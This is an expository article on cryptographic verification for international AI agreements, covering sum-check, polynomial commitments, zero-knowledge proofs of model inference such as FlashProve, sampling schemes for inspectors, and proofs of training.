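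An inspector might think of something simpler, such as recomputing a few entries of *C* chosen at random. If a fraction *p* of the entries is wrong, one random check misses the errors with probability 1 − *p*. Independent checks multiply, so *m* of them all miss with probability

(1 − *p*)^*m*.

If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, 300 random checks miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time. But if only one entry is wrong in a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, each check has about a 6 in 100 million chance of finding it, and a thousand checks would miss it more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

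Proof systems get round this by encoding the data so that a single error changes almost all of the encoding. In Thaler's example, the lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) differ in one place out of three. They become the polynomials 2 + *x* + *x*² and 2 + *x*, and the encoding of each list is the value of its polynomial at every *x* from 0 to 10, again modulo 11.

| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
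|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + *x* + *x*² | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 + *x* | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The longer lists agree only at *x* = 0, so one random check now catches the difference ten times out of eleven. Freivalds' test runs this check on every row of *C* at once, because multiplying *C* by *x* gives the entry at position *r* in each row's encoding.

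### Turning the computation into equations

On its own, the test does not help with an AI agreement, because the verifier has to read all three tables, some of which are the model's weights. The test also doesn't cover the many other operations a network performs between multiplications. The verifier instead wants a SNARK ("succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge"), a short file that proves a whole computation was done correctly.

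The prover first writes down every value in the computation, including the output of every layer, in a list called the witness. Each operation becomes an equation between entries in the list, such as *c* = *a* × *b*, and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The whole numbers modulo a prime form a finite field, a finite set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without leaving the set. Modulo 11, for example, 4 divided by 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11.

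The prime must be large enough that no true result wraps around. Cormode and Hickey (2019) require it to exceed *M*²*n* for a matrix product whose entries are at most *M*. With entries up to 128 and 4,096 rows, the prime must exceed about 67 million, or twice that if the entries can be negative. Both figures fit comfortably in the 31-bit fields that some recent proof systems use.

Some steps of a neural network, such as the curved functions between its layers, are hard to write as additions and multiplications. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that provers handle these steps with a table, fixed in advance, of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs. A lookup argument then proves that every pair in the computation appears in the table.

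This step assumes that the equations describe the whole computation. If the programmer forgets one, the prover can use any value for the part that equation would have constrained and still produce a valid proof.

### The sum-check protocol

The verifier cannot check billions of equations one at a time, but it can combine them by multiplying the error in each by a random number and adding the results. The total is zero if all the equations hold, and is very unlikely to be zero otherwise. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, lets a prover show that a huge sum has the value the prover claims.

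Each entry of a matrix product is a sum. The bottom-right entry in the example above is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, or 6 modulo 11. The line *a*(*x*) = 3 + *x* takes the values 3 and 4 at *x* = 0 and 1, and the line *b*(*x*) = 6 + 2*x* takes the values 6 and 8. If *g*(*x*) is the product of the two lines, the entry is *g*(0) + *g*(1).

1. The prover claims that the sum is 6 and sends the polynomial 7 + *x* + 2*x*², which is *g* modulo 11.
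2. The verifier finds its values at 0 and 1, which are 7 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 6 modulo 11.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, at which the prover's polynomial equals 62, or 7.
4. The verifier works out *a*(5) × *b*(5) = 8 × 16 = 128 for itself. That is also 7, so it accepts.

A prover claiming 7 would have to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the prover would pass for at most two of the 11 random numbers.

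The verifier saves nothing when the sum has two terms, but a sum of 2^*v* terms takes only *v* rounds, using a polynomial *g* with *v* variables. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous claim, then replaces that variable with a random number, which halves the number of terms left. After 30 rounds, a claim about the sum of a billion terms has become a claim about the value of *g* at one random point.

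If *g* has degree at most *d* in each variable, a false claim passes the check with probability at most *vd*/*q*. With *v* = 30 rounds, degree *d* = 2 and a prime *q* near 2^61, this bound is about one in 38 quadrillion. The prover goes through the whole list, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, so its extra work is about two full passes.

Many systems use the GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, to check a whole network. It applies sum-checks layer by layer, starting from the output, and each step reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer before it.

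Sum-check works however powerful the prover's computers are, as long as the prover cannot predict the random numbers and the verifier can find the value of *g* at the final point. That value depends on the secret weights.

### Opening a commitment at one point

A polynomial commitment supplies that value. Before the sum-check begins, the prover publishes a commitment to a polynomial that encodes the weights and the witness. At the end, the prover "opens" the commitment at the random point by sending the polynomial's value there and a short proof that this value matches the commitment. A plain hash of the weights would not work, because the verifier would need the whole file to check it.

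One family of these schemes uses only hash functions. The prover encodes the data much as in the table above, hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. This last hash, called a Merkle root, commits the prover to the whole list but lets it open any single entry. For a list of a million entries, each opening needs only 20 further hashes. The verifier asks for entries at random, and the sampling rule gives its chance of missing a fraud. If a quarter of the positions are inconsistent, 100 openings miss them all about once in three trillion tries. The scheme assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

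Another family of schemes adds up millions of points on an elliptic curve, each multiplied by one of the secret values. These schemes assume that a mathematical problem called the discrete logarithm is too hard to solve, but a large quantum computer could solve it. Some of them, including the popular KZG scheme, also need a trusted setup, in which somebody generates a secret number and destroys it. Anyone who kept the number could forge proofs, so rival states would have to generate it jointly or choose another scheme.

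Once a protocol uses a commitment, its soundness depends on what the prover can compute. Thaler uses the word "proof" only for protocols that remain sound against a prover with unlimited computing power and calls the others "arguments".

### Replacing the verifier's challenges with a hash

So far the verifier has had to be present to send random numbers. The Fiat–Shamir transform, the same hashing method that can replace coin tosses, removes that need.

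The usual analysis assumes that the hash function is a random oracle, an ideal function that gives a fresh random answer to each new input. No real hash function is one, and in some protocols the difference lets a false claim through. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, give the standard bound on what private attempts can achieve even with an ideal hash. A prover that computes the hash *Q* times succeeds with a probability of order

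*Q* × *ε* + *Q*²/2^*κ*,

where *ε* is the largest chance of rescuing a false claim in any single round and *κ* is the length of the hash in bits. For the sum-check above, *ε* is 2/2^61, or one in 2^60. That is ample with a live verifier, and cryptographers often settle for one in 2^40 in that setting. But a prover that could afford 2^60 hashes, as a state probably could, would have a good chance of forging the file. Designers who want forgery to take 2^128 hashes therefore draw the challenges from a much larger field and use a hash of at least 256 bits.

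The result is a SNARK, but it is not yet zero-knowledge, because the prover computes the sum-check polynomials from secret values and these polynomials can leak information. Designers mask them by adding random polynomials, which makes the result a zkSNARK. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, complain that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call a proof "ZK" when it is only short. A state that wanted to protect its weights would have to check that its proofs were zero-knowledge.

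### Chips that round

Every step so far relies on exact arithmetic, but AI chips round after each operation. They store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent, often in 16 or even 8 bits. Because of the rounding, the order of operations can change the answer. In Suiche's example from *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

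*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Thinking Machines, describes how a language model can give different answers to the same question even when its operator has turned off random word choice. Suiche reports that 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different answers. Bitan and colleagues attribute such differences to chips doing parallel additions in an order that programmers cannot control. Thinking Machines, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), instead attributes them to the number of requests a server handles together, which varies with how busy the server is and changes how the chip groups its calculations. If this is right, verification becomes somewhat easier, because a developer can control how it groups requests.

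However, an equation over a finite field must hold exactly, so a difference in the last digit makes it fail. Proof designers have responded in two ways.

The more common response is to convert the model to whole numbers. A weight of 0.7312 multiplied by 4,096 becomes 2,995 after rounding, and the finite field can handle that exactly. Xia and colleagues cite a system in which 12-bit whole numbers closely preserved the output of small language models. But developers today train and serve the floating-point model, then rerun the computation on a whole-number copy for the proof, so the proof is about the copy. An agreement could address this by licensing the whole-number version and requiring the developer to serve it. Ordinary use of the model would then also produce most of the witness. Xia and colleagues list two open questions: whether such formats are accurate enough for training, and how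 to get identical results on different hardware.

The other response is to keep the floating-point numbers and prove something about them. A designer can write the rounding rules as equations, which is exact but requires a lot of computation. Bitan and colleagues instead change the sum-check protocol so that the verifier works with rounded numbers and accepts when the two sides of each check agree within a small tolerance. The protocol then establishes that the claimed sum is close to the true one.

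The tolerance gives the prover a new way to cheat, by making its error a little smaller in every round until it fits inside the tolerance. In the exact protocol, a false claim stays false until the prover gets lucky. Bitan and colleagues show that shrinking the error rarely succeeds if the tolerance is small enough, but this requires very high precision. In their example, which multiplies two lists of 2^30 numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, catching a false claim half the time requires a tolerance 2^111 times smaller than the error. Reducing the chance of a miss to below one in 2^30 requires a factor of 2^227. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so software would have to combine several of them to represent each value.

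The approximate protocol also loses more security than the exact one when a hash replaces the verifier. In the version with complex numbers, if the overall chance of cheating is *ε* over *r* rounds, the chance in a single round is roughly *ε*^(2/*r*). With 30 rounds and an overall chance of one in 2^40, the chance per round is about one in six. A prover working in private could retry each round until it succeeded, using only a few hundred hashes in total. Without much higher precision, the method suits a live verifier better than a published proof.

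It also lacks a polynomial commitment that tolerates rounding, so nobody can yet build a full SNARK from it. In November, *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from single sums to whole circuits of additions and multiplications. The paper also describes a zero-knowledge version, in which the prover sends an amount of data nearly proportional to the length of its secret input. If the secret is a model, the proof would be at least about as long as the weights.

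### Where the prover's time goes

These protocols shift most of the work to the prover, which typically takes hundreds or thousands of times longer than running the computation alone would. Xia and colleagues measured six provers to find which parts of the work take the most time. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Prover and task | Share of proving time |
|---|---|
| zkLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model reading 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments 36%, computing the witness 32% |
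| The same with 2,048 tokens | Witness 44%, opening 26% |
| VeriLoRA, one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, 64 tokens | Opening 47%, witness 4% |
| The same with 2,048 tokens | Opening 26%, witness 16%, much of the rest on lookups |
| DeepProve, a 0.27-billion-parameter model | Commitment 18–25%, opening 5–9%, about half on lookups and sum-checks that its timers cannot separate |
| Expander, a single block of a network | Sum-check 80–85%, commitment and opening together 2–6% |
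| ZKTorch, a small block of a network | Commitment 56%, witness 14% |

No single step takes the most time in every system. The clearest pattern is in how the time for each step depends on the length of the input. VeriLoRA took about 11.5 seconds to open the commitment to the weights whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, because the weights don't change. Opening the commitments to intermediate values took 6 seconds for the shorter input and 55 for the longer one. A developer under an agreement would commit to the weights once and could reuse that commitment in all its later proofs, but it would have to commit to new intermediate values each time.

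The witness also takes up memory. For one fine-tuning step on the 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total, and the step fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover works through one layer at a time. With a 13-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, the step no longer fit on a 40-gigabyte chip.

Faster hardware for one operation may not help much. One group made its sum-checks eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because the commitments then took most of the time. Xia and colleagues tried four improvements to zkLLM's code and cut its total time only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. According to *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026), sum-check remains a bottleneck elsewhere, particularly in zkVMs, which prove that an ordinary program ran correctly.

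Even verifying a proof can be slow. VeriLoRA's proofs took 14 to 31 per cent as long to verify as to generate, and generating them took at least 5,000 times as long as running the plain fine-tuning step on the same machine. Verification was therefore hundreds of times slower than repeating the step. A verifier with the weights would do better to repeat the step, so a proof like this is useful only when the verifier cannot have the weights.

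## Can a provider prove which model produced an answer?

If an agreement lets a company offer the public only a tested model, a verifier has to check, without seeing the weights, which model produced an answer, because the company will not hand them over. Running a trained model is called inference, and verifiable inference means evidence that a given model produced a given output from a given input.

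An answer alone is poor evidence of which model produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two ways a user can get the wrong model without noticing. A routing service, which passes customers' questions to various models, may substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker may tamper with the text on its way to the user. In either case, the reply may still be good. Under an agreement, the developer could also deceive inspectors by showing them one model in March and serving the public a stronger one in June.

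### The protocol

Provable inference, as Anthropic calls it, combines a commitment with a zkSNARK.

1. The developer publishes a commitment *C* to the weights.
2. A user sends a prompt *p*, and the developer's servers return a reply *y*.
3. The developer generates a proof for this exchange and sends it with the reply or afterwards.
4. Anyone who has *C*, *p*, *y* and the proof can run a proof checker, without needing the weights.

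The proof establishes the following statement, in which *M* is the model's architecture written out as a public program:

*There are weights w and a random number r such that C is the commitment to w and r, and M, run with the weights w on the prompt p, outputs y.*

If someone changes a word of the reply, the statement is almost certainly false, so the check also catches tampering on the way to the user.

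Proofs of inference can also link the model that inspectors tested to the one in use. For example, inspectors might ask for a proof with every answer during tests in March, and someone might ask for proofs of ordinary replies in June. If both sets of proofs check against the same commitment *C*, the June replies came from the model tested in March. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, lists this among the uses Anthropic sees for its system.

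The statement covers only the model. A company usually puts its own instructions in front of the user's question, and the same weights can behave very differently with other instructions or with access to other tools. Those instructions are part of *p*, so the developer would have to disclose them or hide them behind a second commitment. An agreement about what the public can do with a model would also need rules for the instructions and tools.

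The verifier also sees the conversation. A zkSNARK can in principle prove a different statement that keeps the prompt and reply secret too, showing only that they match a published hash. A user checking her own reply doesn't need this because she already has the text. An inspectorate checking other people's replies would need it, or would have to read them.

### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

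Serious work on such proofs, known as zero-knowledge machine learning (ZKML), began only a few years ago. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of the resources needed to prove inference. In 2024, the zkLLM system took about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, according to *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal survey on GitHub. A 2025 preprint reported a proving time of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single processor core, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the preprint described no experimental set-up.

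DeepProve, one of the provers that Xia and colleagues timed, covers every token of a reply. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses recursion, in which one proof establishes that a proof checker accepted another. Combining many proofs into one this way can keep the final proof the same size however large the model is. Wang's system also needs no trusted setup.

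Proving outputs from large models remained slow. A system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from a 400-billion-parameter model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). That figure comes from Anthropic's technical report, which compares VerInf with Anthropic's own system.

In August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had solved a problem others considered impossible. It reports speeds of 53 to 77 tokens a second. According to noze's description of the company's technical post, these are early results on one chip, for inputs of up to about 16,000 tokens, with the matrix multiplications converted to whole numbers. Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

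### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops cryptographic proofs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download.

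The provider first commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5-megabyte file, which each user downloads once. The provider has to repeat this step after about 16 million requests, probably because every proof opens some entries of the encoded weights, and the random numbers mixed into the encoding can hide only so many of them. An agreement would have to require a proof that the old and new commitments contain the same weights, since otherwise the provider could switch models at the renewal.

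The proving software then processes finished requests in batches. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives speeds from the project's performance guide for 1,024-token requests on one Nvidia H100, a chip that many data centres use for AI. The software takes about 221 seconds to process a batch of 24 requests, at 111 tokens a second, and about 59 seconds to process a single request, at only 17 tokens a second.

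These two measurements fit a fixed time of about 52 seconds per batch plus about 7 seconds per request. For a batch of 64, this predicts 130 tokens a second. Anthropic measured 123, though it considers batches of that size unreliable on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Most of the fixed time probably goes to loading the weights and opening the commitment to them, which the software can do once per batch. If so, larger batches would add little speed, and designers would have to reduce the 7 seconds per request to go much faster.

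Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for any given token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. The work of proving grows with the number of active parameters. The provider still has to commit to all 400 billion, and the proof has to show that the model picked its experts by its own rule, because otherwise a dishonest provider could pick different ones. The software keeps the weights in about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory and sends them to the chip one layer at a time, so a single H100 can handle a model that Anthropic ran on eight of them for comparison.

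The proofs are built from hash functions, which Anthropic says protects them against quantum computers. Each proof takes up 18.78 megabytes, several thousand times as much as the text it covers. Checking one takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on a single thread, without a GPU. Because the extra threads save so little time, an inspector with many proofs could check them faster by running one per thread, if the machine has enough memory.

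Anthropic measured the overhead by processing the same kind of input with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time per request as vLLM, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load that vLLM handled in the tests. The cryptographer Ron Rothblum puts the overhead of the best zkVMs at ten thousand to a million times the original computation. Those systems have to handle any program, while FlashProve's designers could fit the proof to one kind of neural network. FlashProve took about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens and VerInf took 14.3 hours, so FlashProve was more than 5,000 times faster if the hardware was comparable.

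Ordinary processing of a request takes about 0.13 seconds of GPU time, since proving takes nine seconds and is 72 times slower. Checking the proof takes 17 seconds, over a hundred times longer than the computation it confirms, although the check runs on a much cheaper processor. Like VeriLoRA's proofs, FlashProve's are useful only to people who cannot repeat the computation, including anyone with just an ordinary computer.

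Anthropic made all these measurements itself, but the code is open and the weights are public, so anyone with an H100 and enough memory can repeat them.

### Why ordinary services could not pass the check

FlashProve's proofs apply to a particular version of the model, which a third party compressed to 4-bit weights and which the software runs entirely in whole numbers. FlashProve also assumes deterministic decoding, meaning that at each step the model scores every possible next token and takes the one with the highest score. Commercial services usually pick among the likely tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers.

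To compare the whole-number model with normal practice, researchers used it to score 192 replies from a conventional floating-point system. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of the replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. The researchers did not generate proofs for these replies, but a proof that requires the top token at every position would have been impossible for any of them.

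Two versions of a model can fail nearly every strict comparison even if a user could not tell them apart. Suppose they choose the same next token 99 per cent of the time, independently at each position. A 500-token reply then matches throughout with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent.

If an inspector demanded strict proofs from companies serving Maverick in floating point, an honest company would fail about as often as one that had swapped the model, so a failure would not be evidence of cheating.

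One solution is to license and serve the whole-number version of the model, using software that produces exactly the same numbers as the proving software. In principle, the company could handle random choices by committing in advance to a seed, a number from which it computes all of them. The prompt, the weights and the seed would then determine the reply, and a proof could cover it. The company would have to accept any loss of quality from converting the model to whole numbers.

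The alternative is to relax the match. Ticong describes another scoring policy in FlashProve that tolerates tokens other than the top one, but notes that it gives a narrower assurance. Suppose the rule accepted any of the committed model's five top-ranked tokens. A second model trained on similar text, or trained to imitate the first, might choose from those five most of the time, so a provider using it might pass the check on many short replies. The looser the rule, the more models could have produced the same text. An agreement would need tests of how often other models, and slightly altered copies of the approved one, pass the check.

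FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 English words for the prompt and reply together. That rules out long documents and most extended conversations, and may barely leave room for a company's own instructions. Attestable reports a window about sixteen times larger. Within the limit, covering more of the reply in the proof seems to have little effect on speed. Anthropic's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, but the researchers also checked every token of the reply and measured no difference in speed. This is plausible because a model that processes the whole text at once produces scores for every position anyway.

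FlashProve works only on mixture-of-experts models. A 400-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would use about 24 times as many per token as Maverick does. Ordinary inference would also take more computation, so the overhead ratio might not change much, but each proof would take far longer.

Secrecy is also incomplete, because the proof hides the weights but not the architecture. The verifier learns how many layers and experts the model has and how they fit together. This does not matter for Maverick because Meta has published the design, but American and Chinese developers often keep some details of their designs secret, and a government might want to protect those details from a rival.

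Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk this version does not address. The mathematical definition of zero-knowledge covers the messages the verifier receives but not their timing. Because a provider generates proofs after answering requests, it could release them at fixed times, which should hide most of the variation from a remote verifier. This would not help against someone who can monitor the building's power use.

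The designers wrote formal proofs of the protocol's security in the language Lean, but these proofs do not automatically cover the fast checking program. Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". The code is marked as unmaintained in its repository, and Anthropic has not announced any use of it in its Claude services.

### Checking a sample of replies

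Even if the technical limits disappeared, nobody would prove every reply, because a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much computation as the reply itself. A company that served its customers with 1,000 chips would need at least 72,000 more. An inspectorate can instead ask for proofs of a random sample of replies. The following procedure assumes that the company serves exactly the version of the model that the proofs cover.

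1. At the end of each day, the company publishes a Merkle root of its log, a list of all that day's prompts and replies.
2. The inspectorate chooses entries at random.
3. The company opens those entries and supplies a proof for each.
4. The inspectorate checks the proofs and treats a missing proof as a failure.

The company must answer before it learns which requests are in the sample, because otherwise it could use the approved model for those requests alone. The rule about missing proofs also matters, because a company that used another model cannot produce a valid proof and would be tempted to blame a lost file or a broken machine.

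If 1 per cent of the replies came from another model, 300 randomly chosen proofs would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, by the sampling rule (1 − *p*)^*m*. The inspectorate needs only one failed proof to show that something is wrong, though it would need many more to estimate how much. The number of proofs needed does not depend on the number of replies, so 300 are enough for ten thousand replies or ten million.

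Rarer substitutions need a larger sample. The costs in this table use FlashProve's measured speed and proof size.

| Share of replies from another model | Chance that 300 proofs reveal it | Proofs needed for a 95% chance | Time on one H100 | Size of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 | 46 minutes | 5.6 GB |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 | 7.7 hours | 56 GB |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30,000 | 3.2 days | 563 GB |

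Another option is to prove a fixed share of requests. Proving one in a thousand adds 7.2 to 9.4 per cent to the company's ordinary GPU time. A service that gives a million replies a day would need 1,000 proofs, which take one H100 about two and a half hours. If the company used a different model for 1 per cent of replies, the daily sample would miss this about once in 23,000 days. If it did so for one reply in a thousand, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of catching it in one day and a 95 per cent chance over three days.

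For most services, the 7 to 9 per cent is probably an overestimate. Ticong notes that Anthropic's baseline is the processing of prompts, which a server can read all at once. The server has to write a reply one token at a time, which takes much more chip time per token. A proof covers the finished text in one go, so for a service that writes long replies, proving should take less than 72 times the compute of running the model. How much less depends on the mix of reading and writing, and Anthropic's comparison does not measure that.

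A fixed sample of 300 proofs would add less than 0.03 per cent to the GPU time of a company that handles 100 million replies a day. It would add 2 to 3 per cent for a service with a million replies, and several times the ordinary GPU time for one with only a few thousand. Small providers may need a different rule, or a check that takes less computation but gives less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check, which cuts proving times from minutes to milliseconds by opening only randomly chosen parts of a committed record.

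These checks suit some of Anthropic's proposed uses better than others. According to Razzaq, the company suggests that regulators could enforce a rule that providers serve only approved models, and the sampling procedure fits that use well. It also suggests that regulators could confirm that chips are being used for inference, in support of rules on the pace of AI development. A proof about a reply shows that the committed model gives that reply, but not what the provider's chips did for the rest of the day, so the second use would require accounting for all of the chips' time.

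The sample is also reliable only if the log is complete. A company could answer some users with another model and leave those exchanges out of the log. Users could expose this if every reply came with a receipt containing the hashes that connect it to the published root. A user whose reply was missing from the log would then have evidence to show the inspectorate.

The inspectorate could also open ordinary accounts, send questions, and ask for proofs only after it received the replies. It would not have to read anyone else's conversations. The company must not be able to recognise the inspectors' accounts, or it could treat them better than other accounts. These accounts also would not reveal a stronger model that the company offers only to selected customers, such as its own government's armed forces.

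## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A proof of inference ties a reply to a committed set of weights, but it does not show how the developer produced those weights. Some rules depend on how much computation the training used. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10^25 training operations to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A US executive order used 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in 2025. Both relied on developers to report their own figures, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026.

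A proof of training would give evidence, beyond the developer's word, that a model resulted from a stated procedure and stated data. Researchers can now produce such proofs for small models and for some kinds of fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model. Nobody has produced one for a training run anywhere near either threshold.

### Why a run is harder to prove than a reply

A training run is a long chain of steps, and each step has three parts.

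1. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were.
2. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, the computer works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the loss. The result is the gradient.
3. The optimiser uses the gradient to adjust every weight. The most common kind, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, so each step hands three numbers per weight to the next.

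If *w*ₜ stands for the weights after step *t*, *s*ₜ for the optimiser's averages, *b*ₜ for the batch and *U* for the whole update, the developer has to prove that

(*w*ₜ, *s*ₜ) = *U*(*w*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ₋₁, *b*ₜ) for every step *t*,

and that the starting weights, the data and the final weights all match published commitments.

Proving one training step takes more work than proving one reply. For every matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two more, one to carry the error to the layer below and one to compute the gradient of the weights. The proof must also cover the optimiser's arithmetic and anything random, such as the order of the data. A large run has at least a hundred thousand steps, and each starts from the result of the last, so one incorrect step affects all the later ones.

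Although each training step depends on the one before, a developer that saves the weights and averages between steps can have separate machines prove separate steps, then merge the proofs by recursion. The total amount of work is still very large. The VeriLoRA paper reports that proving a fine-tuning step with its system takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, the proofs for a $100 million training run would cost about $100 billion.

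Large training runs are split across thousands of chips. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The chips add up their gradients at every step, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. While a rounding difference in inference affects one reply, in training it changes the weights that every later step starts from.

### Proofs for small models and for fine-tuning

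Sanjam Garg and colleagues formulated zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023 and tested them on logistic regression, a decades-old method that learns one weight for each input. Their co-author Policharla (2024) reports in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* that proving took about 4,000 times as long as training on a 4-gigabyte dataset. The proof was less than a tenth the size of the data, or under about 400 megabytes. The prover simulates a computation shared among several imaginary parties and lets the verifier inspect some of them. This limits the prover's work, but the proof grows with the computation, so the team used polynomial commitments to compress the training data, the largest part.

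Kaizen followed in 2024 and handled neural networks. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Allen and colleagues credit Kaizen with a better way of combining the proofs of many steps, which any system for long runs will need.

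Proofs of training became practical for language models through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a trained model and changes only some small matrices added to it. The backward pass still has to carry the error through the frozen layers, but it can skip the gradients of the frozen weights, and the optimiser has far fewer numbers to update. VeriLoRA proves one training step in 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, after a one-off commitment that takes 156 to 554 seconds. Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, needed 327 seconds to prove a step for a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens. At VeriLoRA's speeds, one chip could prove a job of 1,000 steps in less than three days.

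*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step with 2,048 tokens. The system merges the step proofs into one final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. It also binds the proof to a committed list of data sources and licences, with quotas on how much of each source the developer may use. An agreement could use a similar quota to keep certain data out of fine-tuning. The resulting model is about 2 to 3 per cent worse by one standard measure of prediction, because the arithmetic uses whole numbers. Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as not reported, so it is unclear whether this system is faster than VeriLoRA or was only used on a smaller model.

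| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 4 GB of data | The whole training | About 4,000 times the training |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | Each full training step | 15 minutes a step |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters | Each LoRA step | 122–249 seconds a step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Size not reported | Each LoRA step, plus data quotas | 17–31 seconds a step |
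| VeriDP | Up to 11.2 million parameters | Limits and noise applied to gradients for privacy | 0.3–8.5 seconds per training example |

These times come from different hardware and security levels, so they show the scale of each system and not a ranking.

A proof of fine-tuning takes the base model as given. To prove a model's full history, the developer would have to link proofs for the data, the original training, the fine-tuning and the model's replies. Balan, Learney and Wood knew of no system that did this when they wrote *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* in mid-2025.

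### Proving the result instead of the run

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training. Their protocol instead certifies the score that a finished, committed model gets on inputs the verifier picks.

1. The verifier names the objective, usually the loss, and the range of values it will accept.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. Only then does the verifier choose the test texts and send them.
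4. The developer runs the model on the texts and proves the resulting score, without revealing the weights.

The loss is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39 per token. The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because a developer that knew the texts beforehand could train the model on them. Similarly, a prover must fix a matrix product before learning the random number.

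The proof covers one forward pass, regardless of how many steps the training took. For a 512-token input, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking took under half a second. Liang and colleagues benchmarked only the main operations of the network, so a complete proof would probably take longer.

The verifier could instead choose an objective that compares the model's loss on two groups of people to test fairness, or one that scores how often the model refuses dangerous requests. This suits rules about what a model can do. It can't check a limit on training compute, because a developer that used ten times the permitted operations can prove its model's score as easily as one that kept to the limit.

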